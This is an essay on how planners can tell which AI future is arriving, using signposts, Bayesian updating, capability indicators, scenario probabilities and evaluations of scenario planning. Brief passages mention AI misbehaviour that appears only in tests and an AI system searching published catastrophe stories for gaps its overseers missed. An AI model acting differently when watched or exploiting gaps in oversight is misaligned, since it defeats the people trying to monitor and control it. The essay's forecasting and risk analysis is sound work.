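If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it should keep falling steeply if AI's contributions are taking over as the cause. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate and in almost three years at the old rate. A continued steep fall would count heavily against the backlog explanation. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the loss also falls more slowly as it approaches its floor, and OpenAI says nobody knows where that floor is.

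## Telling which AI future is arriving

The two explanations for the sudden fall in pretraining loss predict different losses a few months from now, so waiting will help decide between them. Planners can judge which scenario is arriving in the same way if they choose signposts in advance. A signpost is an observable event or measurement that would favour one scenario over others.

### Making a signpost

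The school board could start with two scenarios, one in which part-time school spreads and one in which families stay with full-time school. AI tutors improve in both, so the board couldn't use that improvement to tell which one was arriving. Enrolment would differ between the two, but only after families had left. The board needs an earlier sign, such as the number of parents who ask whether their child can attend mornings only.

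Suppose about 20 parents ask in a normal year. The board could decide now that 60 requests during 2027 would count in favour of part-time school, and put the review on its agenda for January 2028. Without a threshold, members could call 45 requests a clear sign or a blip, depending on what they already believed. The review date matters because the lack of a rise is also evidence. If only 20 parents have asked by then, the board should think part-time school less likely than before.

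Requests for mornings are a leading indicator, which changes before the outcome the board cares about, while enrolment is a lagging indicator, which changes afterwards. Bookings of church halls might change earlier than either, but most people who book a hall aren't starting a school, so tracking bookings would give the board earlier warning but more false alarms. An indicator can lead one outcome and lag another. For example, AI companies' revenue lags what their models can do but may lead the effect on jobs.

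### How far a signpost should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. The planner multiplies each scenario's starting weight by the chance of seeing the signal if that scenario were true, then divides each product by their sum.

The OECD's four classes of AI progress can serve as the scenarios, although their numbers are out of date. Suppose a planner keeps the four classes but updates their starting point to December 2026, with a time horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Her signpost is a measured horizon of at least 320 hours, or about two working months, by the end of 2027. She gives the four scenarios equal starting weights. The chances in the third column are invented.

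| Class | Horizon after a year | Chance of the signal | Starting weight | Weight if it appears | Weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 80 hours | 2% | 25% | 1% | 45% |
| Progress Slows | 250 hours | 30% | 25% | 16% | 32% |
| Progress Continues | 400 hours | 65% | 25% | 36% | 16% |
| Progress Accelerates | 580 hours | 85% | 25% | 47% | 7% |

For Progress Accelerates, the product is 25% × 85%, or 21.25%. The four products add up to 45.5%, and 21.25/45.5 is 47%. The signal would nearly rule out a stall but would barely separate the top two classes, because their horizons are close together after a year. After two years they would differ by a factor of more than ten, so a later signpost would separate them much better but leave less time to act.

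Now suppose the signal is that some company releases a better model in 2027, with a 95% chance in every class. Each product is 23.75% and the total is 95%, so every weight is 25% again and the planner has learned nothing about which class is more likely. Much AI news is like this, including some that is exciting.

The planner can also easily count one piece of evidence several times. The signal multiplies the odds of Progress Accelerates against Progress Slows by 85/30, or about 2.8. If she sees the same new model do well on three similar tests and updates three times, she multiplies the odds by almost 23.

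Bayes' rule compares only the scenarios on the list, and they may all be wrong. Counted from late 2025, the OECD's original formulas imply horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours in December 2026 for the three scenario classes in which progress does not stall, but the reported figure was about 40 hours. Updating on that figure would have moved weight to Progress Accelerates, even though its formula was too low by a factor of four. METR's change of tasks may account for some of that gap. Still, when a signal is unlikely in every scenario, the planner should write a new scenario as well as change the weights.

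### The indicators people watch

| Indicator | Latest value | What it helps to tell apart | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | About a working week at 50% success | A stall and continued growth | How well AI does messier work |
| Capability indices | Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | Steady and accelerating progress | What caused the acceleration |
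| Coding speed-up | Estimates from 1.04 to 12 times | AI that helps researchers a little and AI that transforms their work | Which estimate to believe |
| Revenue | $68 billion a year at Anthropic's third-quarter rate | Strong and weak demand | Whether customers are replacing staff |
| Computing power | Power of chips sold each quarter doubling every nine months | Continued growth and a hardware slowdown | Progress from better methods |
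| Incidents | 19 cases published by OpenAI by mid-October | Misbehaviour in use and misbehaviour only in tests | Whether incidents or disclosures are rising |

A capability index combines many tests into one score, so it can keep rising after models have mastered some of them. The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's own version of an index by Epoch AI. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's researchers put the range at 1.5 to 2.8 after their stay at the company. They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth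 in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The cause matters because a company can't increase its spending this fast for ever, whereas better AI could keep speeding up the work on its successors.

Computing power is the most useful leading indicator of a slowdown, because companies have to buy chips before they can train models on them. New AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, after growing much faster in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026).

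Revenue is harder to interpret. The technology publisher O'Reilly sorts signs of the future by whether they favour an "economic singularity", in which AI soon does most mental work, or AI as a normal technology. It counted the likelihood that Anthropic would go public before OpenAI as a very strong sign of normal technology. Anthropic has since gone public, and in the same season METR found the strongest evidence yet of accelerating AI research, also at Anthropic. Growing sales and a successful share offering fit both scenarios. Most of O'Reilly's other signs, such as company AI projects that stall at the pilot stage, have no threshold or date, so people who favour different scenarios could each interpret the same year's events as support.

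### Coding speed-up, a signal that is hard to read

If AI makes programmers at AI companies much faster, better AI should arrive sooner. Coding speed-up is therefore a valuable leading indicator, but estimates of it vary widely.

METR ran the first careful trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In a later study, METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was an underestimate because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

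Anthropic's staff estimated far larger speed-ups. In an April 2026 survey, their estimate was about 4 times. By October, users of the company's best internal model estimated about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Those answers came partly from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. The developers in the first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce the April figure to about 2.7 times, still well above any speed-up METR has measured relative to working without AI.

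Counting code output isn't enough to tell how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled why output and research speed can diverge. If programmers spend half their time on other work, such as deciding what to build, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double their output. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of their time, so it is more likely that they now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

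In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because nobody had to work without AI, this design should reduce the problem of who agrees to take part. But it measures only the gain from one model to another, and the pilot had a single task.

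Some of the estimates are compatible because they measure different things. If AI speeds up fourfold the tasks that used to take two-thirds of a researcher's time, the whole job takes 1/3 + (2/3)/4, or half as long. The pace of research would then double, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic.

Forecasts depend heavily on which estimate is used. Kokotajlo has used a simple model in which AI can take over coding once the speed-up reaches 20 times, and the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. Reaching that point takes 33 months from a starting speed-up of 1.2 times, 13 months from 4 times, and about four months from 12 times.

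### Canaries

Most of these indicators are trends that someone has already measured. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose a way to decide what to watch. Planners ask experts from different fields which milestones lie between today's AI and some important outcome. Together, the experts draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to the ones it would make possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a candidate "canary", named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air.

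One of Cremer and Whittlestone's candidates was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it. They expected it to lead to several other abilities, such as learning continually and revising old conclusions. On the school board's map, a tutor that notices when a child has stopped trying might let schools use AI with younger children, leave pupils alone with it for half a day, and trust its reports on their progress. A tutor with a more natural voice might lead to none of these. The board should therefore watch for the first, even if the second gets more publicity.

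The map can be wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mostly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and it could do nothing else, though many people had thought a machine would need general intelligence to win. Still, a map gives a reason why a signal should matter, and other experts can dispute a particular arrow.

### A monitoring scheme with triggers

appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, by a German nonprofit, describes a full monitoring scheme based on evidence from February 2026. It gives three projections for the next 36 months: Plateau (5%), Continued Pace (50%) and Accelerated (45%). The institute plans to check test results weekly and company news daily, review its probabilities every quarter and publish a new edition every year.

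Certain events trigger an earlier review, including a METR time horizon above 24 hours, the sale of 50,000 humanoid robots by a major manufacturer, and serious harm from an AI failure. The institute then has two weeks to gather the evidence before it reassesses the probabilities. If any probability changes by more than five percentage points, the institute publishes an explanation. These rules are much better than a list of interesting signs because outsiders can check whether the institute followed them.

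Some of the triggers don't distinguish between scenarios. The institute treats a horizon above 24 hours as evidence for Accelerated. But it gives the best horizon at the time as 6 hours 34 minutes and the doubling time as about seven months, and at that rate the horizon would pass 24 hours in about 13 months. Continued Pace therefore predicts the same signal, and only an early crossing favours Accelerated. The horizon had reached about 40 hours by November 2026, which was early enough to count, and a deadline in the trigger would have made this clear. Similarly, the institute expects scores above 90% on SWE-bench, the bug-fixing test, under Continued Pace, but elsewhere treats them as a sign of Accelerated.

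The trigger for serious harm counts as evidence for Plateau, since a disaster might lead governments to halt development. But disasters are probably more likely when AI is improving fast. The institute should therefore treat the accident, which may be evidence of rapid progress, separately from a government's decision to halt development, which would slow progress.

### How signposts fail

A test with few unsolved hard questions left can mislead forecasters in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast made seven weeks earlier. In January, Cotra expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours and solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time. In March, she raised her year-end guess to more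 than 100 hours. The figure reported in November was about 40 hours, which is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess.

Small choices also matter more near the top of a test. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) described a single correction to the statistical model that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. A team can divide a year's project into pieces of a few weeks, so AI that can do the pieces might do much of the project too.

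The most informative models may be unreleased. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress at Anthropic. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. A signpost that relies on public releases will therefore tend to be late. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to report indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research, which would help reduce this delay.

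Even people with the same data can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says the models may already have crossed its early warning threshold. Naam describes one of Anthropic's thresholds as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, so the company could say it was below the threshold, while a critic who counted the whole increase could say it had reached it. To prevent this, a company would have to settle the method of calculation in advance and let somebody else do the calculation.

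Finally, the warning may come too late to act on. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cautions that scientists may not agree on the danger until an emergency is very close. It recommends that governments write emergency plans in advance, decide what would trigger them and practise them in drills.

The trigger has to allow for the time a response takes. Suppose an agency wants new computer defences in place before AI can complete hacking tasks that would take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. appliedAI Institute puts the time for a large public IT purchase at 12 to 24 months. If the agency needs 18 months and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon will double five times in that period, growing 32-fold. The agency must therefore start when the horizon is about 62 hours, not far above the level reported in November 2026. Many officials will still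 think the danger remote at that point. The agency could start with a step that is easy to reverse, such as drafting the contract, and set a second threshold for signing it.

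## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

A planner who updates on signposts has to start with some probability for each scenario. Most published AI scenarios don't give one, though the appliedAI Institute's projections do. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the OECD's four classes because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. Scenario planners and forecasters have disagreed for decades about whether scenarios should carry probabilities.

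### The case for leaving them out

The usual argument against attaching probabilities to scenarios is that the numbers have no basis under deep uncertainty. The Government Office for Science holds that more data and calculation can resolve risk but not uncertainty. A number may also look more solid than it is. *Value of Precision* quotes an intelligence textbook by Mark Lowenthal, who asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

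Forecasting tournaments have weakened this premise for short-term questions. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four years of tournaments, funded by an American intelligence research agency, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for more than 500 events, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Every event was unique, yet some volunteers consistently forecast well. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, report that the best volunteers scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the winning team, so he has an interest in the result. But he and Scoblic concede that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing on questions three to five years ahead. The premise is therefore still somewhat persuasive for a school board reading about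 2030 at the end of 2026.

The British scenarios are also hard to assign probabilities to, because the Government Office for Science says they aren't mutually exclusive and expects the real future to mix elements of all five. Nobody could say in 2030 whether Slow Burn had happened, so a 20% chance of Slow Burn has no clear meaning. The OECD's classes divide up the possible rates of progress, so assigning them probabilities is much easier.

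Opponents of probabilities also say that readers plan only for the most likely scenario. A board that hears 70%, 20% and 10% may forget the last one, although a 10% chance of losing $30 million is worse on average than a 70% chance of losing $2 million. The worry is reasonable but rests more on planners' experience than on experiments. Leaving the numbers out may not help, because readers can still choose a favourite, often the scenario closest to what they already expected. Printing each scenario's cost beside its probability seems a better remedy.

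The last premise, that plausibility is enough to test a plan, is often true. If a law banning AI tutors is plausible and the board's contract has no exit clause, the board has found a fault it can fix cheaply without knowing the odds. But suppose protection against a ban costs $500,000 and a ban would cost the board $5 million. The protection is worth buying only if the chance of a ban is above 10%. The board then has to judge whether the chance is that high, though it doesn't need an exact probability.

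### The case for putting them in

People who choose which scenarios to publish have already judged likelihood. The Government Office for Science, for example, discarded combinations that it found implausible or incoherent. Incoherence is a matter of logic, but calling a combination implausible means that its probability is too low to include. Readers can't tell whether the cut-off was one in a thousand or one in ten. Sorting futures into "too unlikely" and "likely enough" takes much less knowledge than giving each a percentage, which is a good reason to publish the cut-off.

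Readers also have limited money and time. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an estimate that the United States spends $1.25 trillion a year on national security and point out that events such as COVID-19 still surprise it. They describe four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to collapse. A government can't prepare fully for all four, so it has to favour some of them.

Treating every scenario equally still assigns them weights. Of the five British scenarios, two have AI progress slowing, two have it continuing, and one has a take-off. An official who gives each scenario a fifth of her attention has in effect put a 40% probability on a slowdown. If the office had split Slow Burn, one of the slowdown scenarios, into two, she would have put 50% on a slowdown without any new evidence about AI.

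Finally, nobody can score a claim that has no number. Tetlock found that events political experts were completely certain would happen did so only 80% of the time. He could measure this because the experts had given percentages. Percentages also make it possible to measure whether people change their minds enough. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, compares how far experts moved after a surprise with how far their own earlier numbers implied they should. "Foxes", who were open-minded and comfortable with complexity, moved about 59% of the way. "Hedgehogs", who were surest that they understood the forces behind events, moved 19%.

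The appliedAI Institute put 5% on Plateau, 50% on Continued Pace and 45% on Accelerated, so anyone can work out its Brier score once the outcome is known. The score here is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and the result, counted as 1 for the projection that comes true and 0 for the others, and lower is better. If Accelerated comes true, the institute scores 0.05² + 0.50² + 0.55², or about 0.56. Someone who gave each projection a third would score 0.67. If progress reaches a plateau, the institute scores 1.36, about twice the score for equal probabilities. The British and OECD scenario sets carry no probabilities, so they can't be scored this way.

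### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Even people who favour probabilities should be careful about estimating them from a story. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland that year. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

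The second answer should have been lower. Relations could break down for many reasons, and an invasion of Poland is only one of them. The probability of A and B together is P(A) × P(B given A), which cannot exceed P(B). Judging the combination more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction error.

The effect was smaller for a question about oil. The analysts put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of such a fall together with a dramatic price rise at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people asked about falling consumption already think of high prices, so mentioning a price rise increases their estimate less.

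No analyst in Istanbul saw both versions of a question, so none knowingly contradicted themselves. But people make the same error even when they see the two statements side by side. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students which was more probable, that a man picked at random had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second. The share fell to 29% when the second statement gave the age of a different man. A plausible causal link seems to produce much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people consider how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both occurring together.

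A scenario is a long chain of causes. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole path is 0.8^10, or about 11%, though a reader who agrees with every step might finish the story fairly convinced. Even at 90% a step, the chance would be only about 35%, and AI 2027 has far more than ten steps.

The phrase "given that all the earlier ones have happened" matters because sceptics can misuse this arithmetic by multiplying probabilities estimated separately. Suppose each of the ten steps has an 80% chance when considered alone, but they all depend on fast AI progress. Once the first has happened, each of the others might have a 95% chance. The path then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95^9, or about 50%, whereas multiplying the ten separate estimates gives about 11%. Even when a path does have an 11% chance, the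 outcome at its end could be more likely, because other paths may also lead to it.

### Tetlock's scenario experiments

In the same 2005 book, Tetlock reported that working through several scenarios instead of one led people to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%. He asked specialists and other well-informed people about the futures of Canada, which Quebec might have left, and of Japan's economy. They gave probabilities to a set of outcomes, then worked through detailed stories that led to them. The stories made the outcomes easier to imagine, and people raised their probabilities for many of them without lowering the rest enough, even though only one of the outcomes could happen.

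Suppose a school board member assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three futures for her schools. After reading a good story about each, she raises them to 55%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 125%. She can divide each figure by 1.25 to bring the total back to 100%, which gives 44%, 32% and 24%. But she has then moved probability from the most likely future to the other two, even though she has learned only that someone can write a good story about each.

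The foxes were more susceptible to scenarios than the hedgehogs, although they were normally the better forecasters. An open-minded person can take every story seriously, while a hedgehog dismisses the ones that don't fit. So the people a planner would most want in a scenario workshop may also need the most protection from its effects. Leaving out probabilities would only hide any confusion the stories cause. Participants could instead write down their probabilities before reading the stories and give a reason for every later change.

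### When one story can stand for many

Scenario planners can reply that nobody is meant to believe the details. On this view, a scenario represents a group of similar futures, and a reader should ask how likely the group is. For example, a story about an AI tutor that launches in March and empties a tenth of the classrooms by September can represent every future in which many families leave schools for AI tutors.

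A scenario can stand for a family of similar futures if its details can change without changing what the reader should do. If only three of a scenario's ten steps matter to the board's decision, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the family has a probability of about 51%, compared with 11% for the full ten-step story. Someone also has to define where the family ends, for example at 10% of pupils leaving by 2030. Otherwise people will judge the story when they want a low number and the family when they want a high one.

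Hobbs and colleagues describe four classes of scenario, each covering a broad range of progress. Each class has two variants that differ in their details. In one variant, for example, AI improves at everything except remembering what it learns. One could reasonably give each class a probability and each variant a smaller share of it. This approach fails when a story's lesson depends on one particular event. In AI 2027, a single committee's decision determines whether humans keep control or go extinct, so a reader can't treat that decision as an incidental detail.

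### Attaching questions to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock think scenarios give too broad a view of the future and forecasts give too narrow a view. They propose attaching a cluster of short-term questions to a distant scenario instead of assigning it a probability directly. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. The question "Will China threaten American interests?" fails this test. The questions should also be diverse, so that the assessment of the scenario doesn't depend on a single event, and should include some whose answers would count against the scenario.

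For the scenario in which China triumphs, they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. Skilled forecasters then put probabilities on the answers, and these forecasts, unlike ordinary signposts, can change before anything has happened. If the chance of China taking the island rose from 10% to 20%, the American navy would want to know, but a strategist should wait to see whether the other forecasts were moving in the same direction.

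A changed forecast on one question seldom moves a scenario's probability far, which is why Scoblic and Tetlock want a cluster of questions. Suppose the school board thinks part-time school has a 50% chance of spreading by 2030 if the legislature relaxes attendance rules next year, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If forecasters put the chance of relaxed rules at 10%, the probability that part-time school spreads is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20%, or 23%. If they double their forecast to 20%, that probability rises only to 26%.

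But the 50% and the 20% are themselves judgements about 2030, and no tournament will score them soon. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* similarly argues that short-run questions help only if the events are real precursors of the long-run danger. The television question could mislead, because in March 2025 the American government took most of Voice of America off the air. If the Chinese network gained the larger audience as a result, that would be evidence about American policy more than about China's rise.

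Several groups have tried combining scenarios with forecasts. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a simplified version that combines forecasts of measurable quantities that bear on a broad scenario, such as rising tension between the United States and China. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman break each scenario into driving forces and then into signals, which they turn into forecasting questions. They keep the questions whose answers would be most useful and feed the forecasts back into the scenarios. When an answer contradicts a key assumption, they re-examine the scenario. They have used the approach to map how AI might change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products.

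### Dark Speculation

Question clusters need a scenario to start from, but for AI catastrophes the worst gap may be the scenarios nobody has written. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing these missing scenarios and giving each one a probability and a cost. The method is based on an American terrorism insurance programme in which the government describes an imaginary attack in detail and insurers estimate what they would have to pay.

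Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those known only to God. Their process moves events from the last group into the second:

1. An agency writes one detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for real events.
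4. The agency adds the real and imagined risks together.
5. It publishes the story and the new total.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

For events that have happened, frequency (λ) is the number of events (N) divided by the years of observation (T), and severity (ξ) is the average loss. Multiplying frequency by severity gives the expected loss per year. For imagined events, the underwriters have to supply both numbers. If individual losses have variance σ², the yearly total has variance λ(σ² + ξ²). The figures below are invented, and every loss of a given kind is the same size, so σ is zero.

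| Kind of event | Frequency | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed AI incidents | 6 in 3 years | $50 million | $100 million | $71 million |
| Imagined catastrophe | 1 in 50 years | $20 billion | $400 million | $2.8 billion |

The total expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who never speculates may still think casually of some catastrophes. If she counts a share π of the imagined risk, her estimate is off by (π − 1)λξ. With π at a quarter, the error is −0.75 × $400 million = −$300 million, so she reports $200 million instead of $500 million. She also greatly underestimates how bad one year could be, since nearly all the variance comes from the catastrophe.

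This formula measures her error against the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the estimated losses but assume that they average out to zero. If the true frequency were one in 500 years, the imagined risk would be worth $40 million a year, the correct total would be $140 million, and the analyst who didn't speculate would be closer. There is no record of past catastrophes to check either frequency against.

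Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can be sceptical. Writers may get carried away when they imagine the end of the world, and calmer underwriters can then give the story a frequency close to zero. But if the underwriters are equally anxious, a single story could push the total past the point at which a regulator bans something. Separation alone also doesn't prevent the conjunction error, since the analysts in Istanbul made it when judging scenarios they hadn't written. It would help to have some underwriters estimate the frequency of the outcome alone before they read the story.

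The underwriters also need to know whether they are pricing one specific scenario or all scenarios like it. An attack on a named street corner at eleven in the morning has almost no chance of happening exactly as written. If they price the whole group of similar attacks, the agency must not count that group again when its next scenario moves the attack to another city.

The stories can be useful even if the frequencies are rough. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include a step at which somebody could have prevented the disaster, so that underwriters can price the disaster with and without that defence. If monitoring halved the frequency of the catastrophe in the table, it would save an average of $200 million a year. Even if the underwriters had overestimated the frequency tenfold, monitoring would save $20 million a year, so it would still be worth buying at $10 million a year.

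The agency should keep writing stories as long as the next one is worth more than it costs to write and price. In the model, the benefit is largest in the early rounds. The mathematics assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely, but a newly discovered software weakness could lead to several attacks in a row. Publishing the stories is also risky, because criminals can read them, and so can an AI system looking for something its overseers haven't thought of. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, but then fewer people could check the numbers.

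## Whether these methods improve judgement

A probability lets people score a scenario, but a school board that holds a two-day scenario workshop also wants to know whether it will decide better afterwards. Accuracy is the wrong test because scenario planners don't claim to predict the future. The board could check whether its members consider a wider range of AI futures, notice changes earlier or make better decisions, or whether its schools eventually improve. Each of these is harder to trace to the workshop than the one before, because more has happened in between.

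Wider expectations are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow. Suppose a board member is 90% sure that between 40% and 50% of pupils will use an AI tutor every week in 2028, while a colleague's 90% range is 20% to 80%. Statisticians can score such a range by adding its width to 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If the true share is 58%, she scores 10 + 20 × 8, or 170, and he scores 60. But if it is 45%, she scores 10 and he still scores 60.

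There is less evidence on whether scenario planning improves judgement than its long history would suggest. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* finds surprisingly few rigorous evaluations and a great many success stories, which it describes as extremely weak scientific evidence. The most famous of these stories is Shell's.

### Experiments on confidence and choice

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, reported two experiments in which MBA students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave wider confidence ranges after using scenarios. There was no control group, so some of the widening may have come from thinking about the question a second time. Schoemaker's explanation is that a detailed story seems more likely than it should, as in Tetlock's experiments, and that this bias offsets people's overconfidence in their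 first guess. The effect would help people whose ranges were too narrow, but it would mislead anyone whose range was already about right.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek that found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates forecast matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the difference might be explained by the control group or by the MBA students knowing more about their questions.

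They then ran tests on working experts, including company heads, transport executives and government planners. The experts attended one-day workshops for a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency, where they considered possible investments in American freight transport over the next 30 years. They judged the investments a few days before the workshop and again after hearing how the investments fared in several scenarios. At the port, average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after, although the experts had changed 198 of 285 judgements. Studies have now found that scenarios can raise confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged, so planners can't promise that using them will correct overconfidence.

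These workshops had no control group either, and people often answer the same question differently a week later. But random inconsistency wouldn't produce the direction of the changes at the port. The experts also gave their views after a morning spent in a single scenario. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements about it were more favourable than before, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. For investments the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changed judgements were less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The groups' votes decided which investments counted as useful, so the experts may have been responding to each other as much as to the scenario.

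The result most relevant to the school board comes from the federal agency, where 27 experts chose one of four ways to fund each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. After the scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, and the combined share for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%. The experts could see from the questionnaire which options were more flexible, and after a day spent on uncertainty they may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although they came from 27 people who had spent the day together.

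Even if the shift is real, flexibility isn't always better. One-year contracts, for example, are a poor deal if the tutor is very likely to stay useful.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. For example, a board might accept a plan when told that 90% of families will stay, but reject it when told that 10% will leave. Scenario planning also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated that quality themselves. People who have just finished an interesting exercise may think well of their decisions. The framing result is firmer because it doesn't rely on self-ratings.

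*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) used a business game instead of self-ratings. Players had to change strategy to succeed. Those who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. Scenarios helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. The leaders of the Johnson Space Center, who rejected their planners' scenarios after decades of success, were in a similar position.

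The game always rewarded change, but in real life the old strategy is often still the best one. Suppose scenarios make a board 20 percentage points more likely to switch strategies, whether or not it should. If a necessary switch gains $5 million and an unnecessary one costs $2 million, the scenarios pay off on average only when the chance that the board needs to switch is above 2/7, or about 29%. A version of the game in which some players did best by keeping their strategy would show whether scenarios help people recognise when to switch or just make them switch more often.

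### A horizon scan ten years later

Evidence on whether scanning gives earlier notice comes mainly from conservation. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in 2006 before conservationists had discussed what it might do to the environment. Sutherland thought they could have anticipated it if they had been looking. In 2009 he organised a scan for little-known issues that might affect wildlife around the world, and the participants chose 15.

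Ten years later, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten Years On*, checked what had become of them:

| Development by 2019 | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5, including microplastics, synthetic meat and mobile sensors for environmental monitoring |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

A topic counted as a hit if it had developed in the scientific literature and the news. By that standard, 11 of the 15 topics grew at least moderately, though Sutherland and Ockendon's blog post rounds this up to almost all. Fifteen topics are too few to establish a rate. If they were a random sample of what such scans produce, the true share of major successes could be from about 15% to 58%.

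Growing coverage is also a lenient measure of a scan's success, because scientists publish more every year on most subjects and a scan in a well-read journal may itself attract researchers to a topic. Scientists had been writing about microplastics since at least 2004, so the scan was early for conservation organisations but not for everyone. Sutherland was also assessing his own work.

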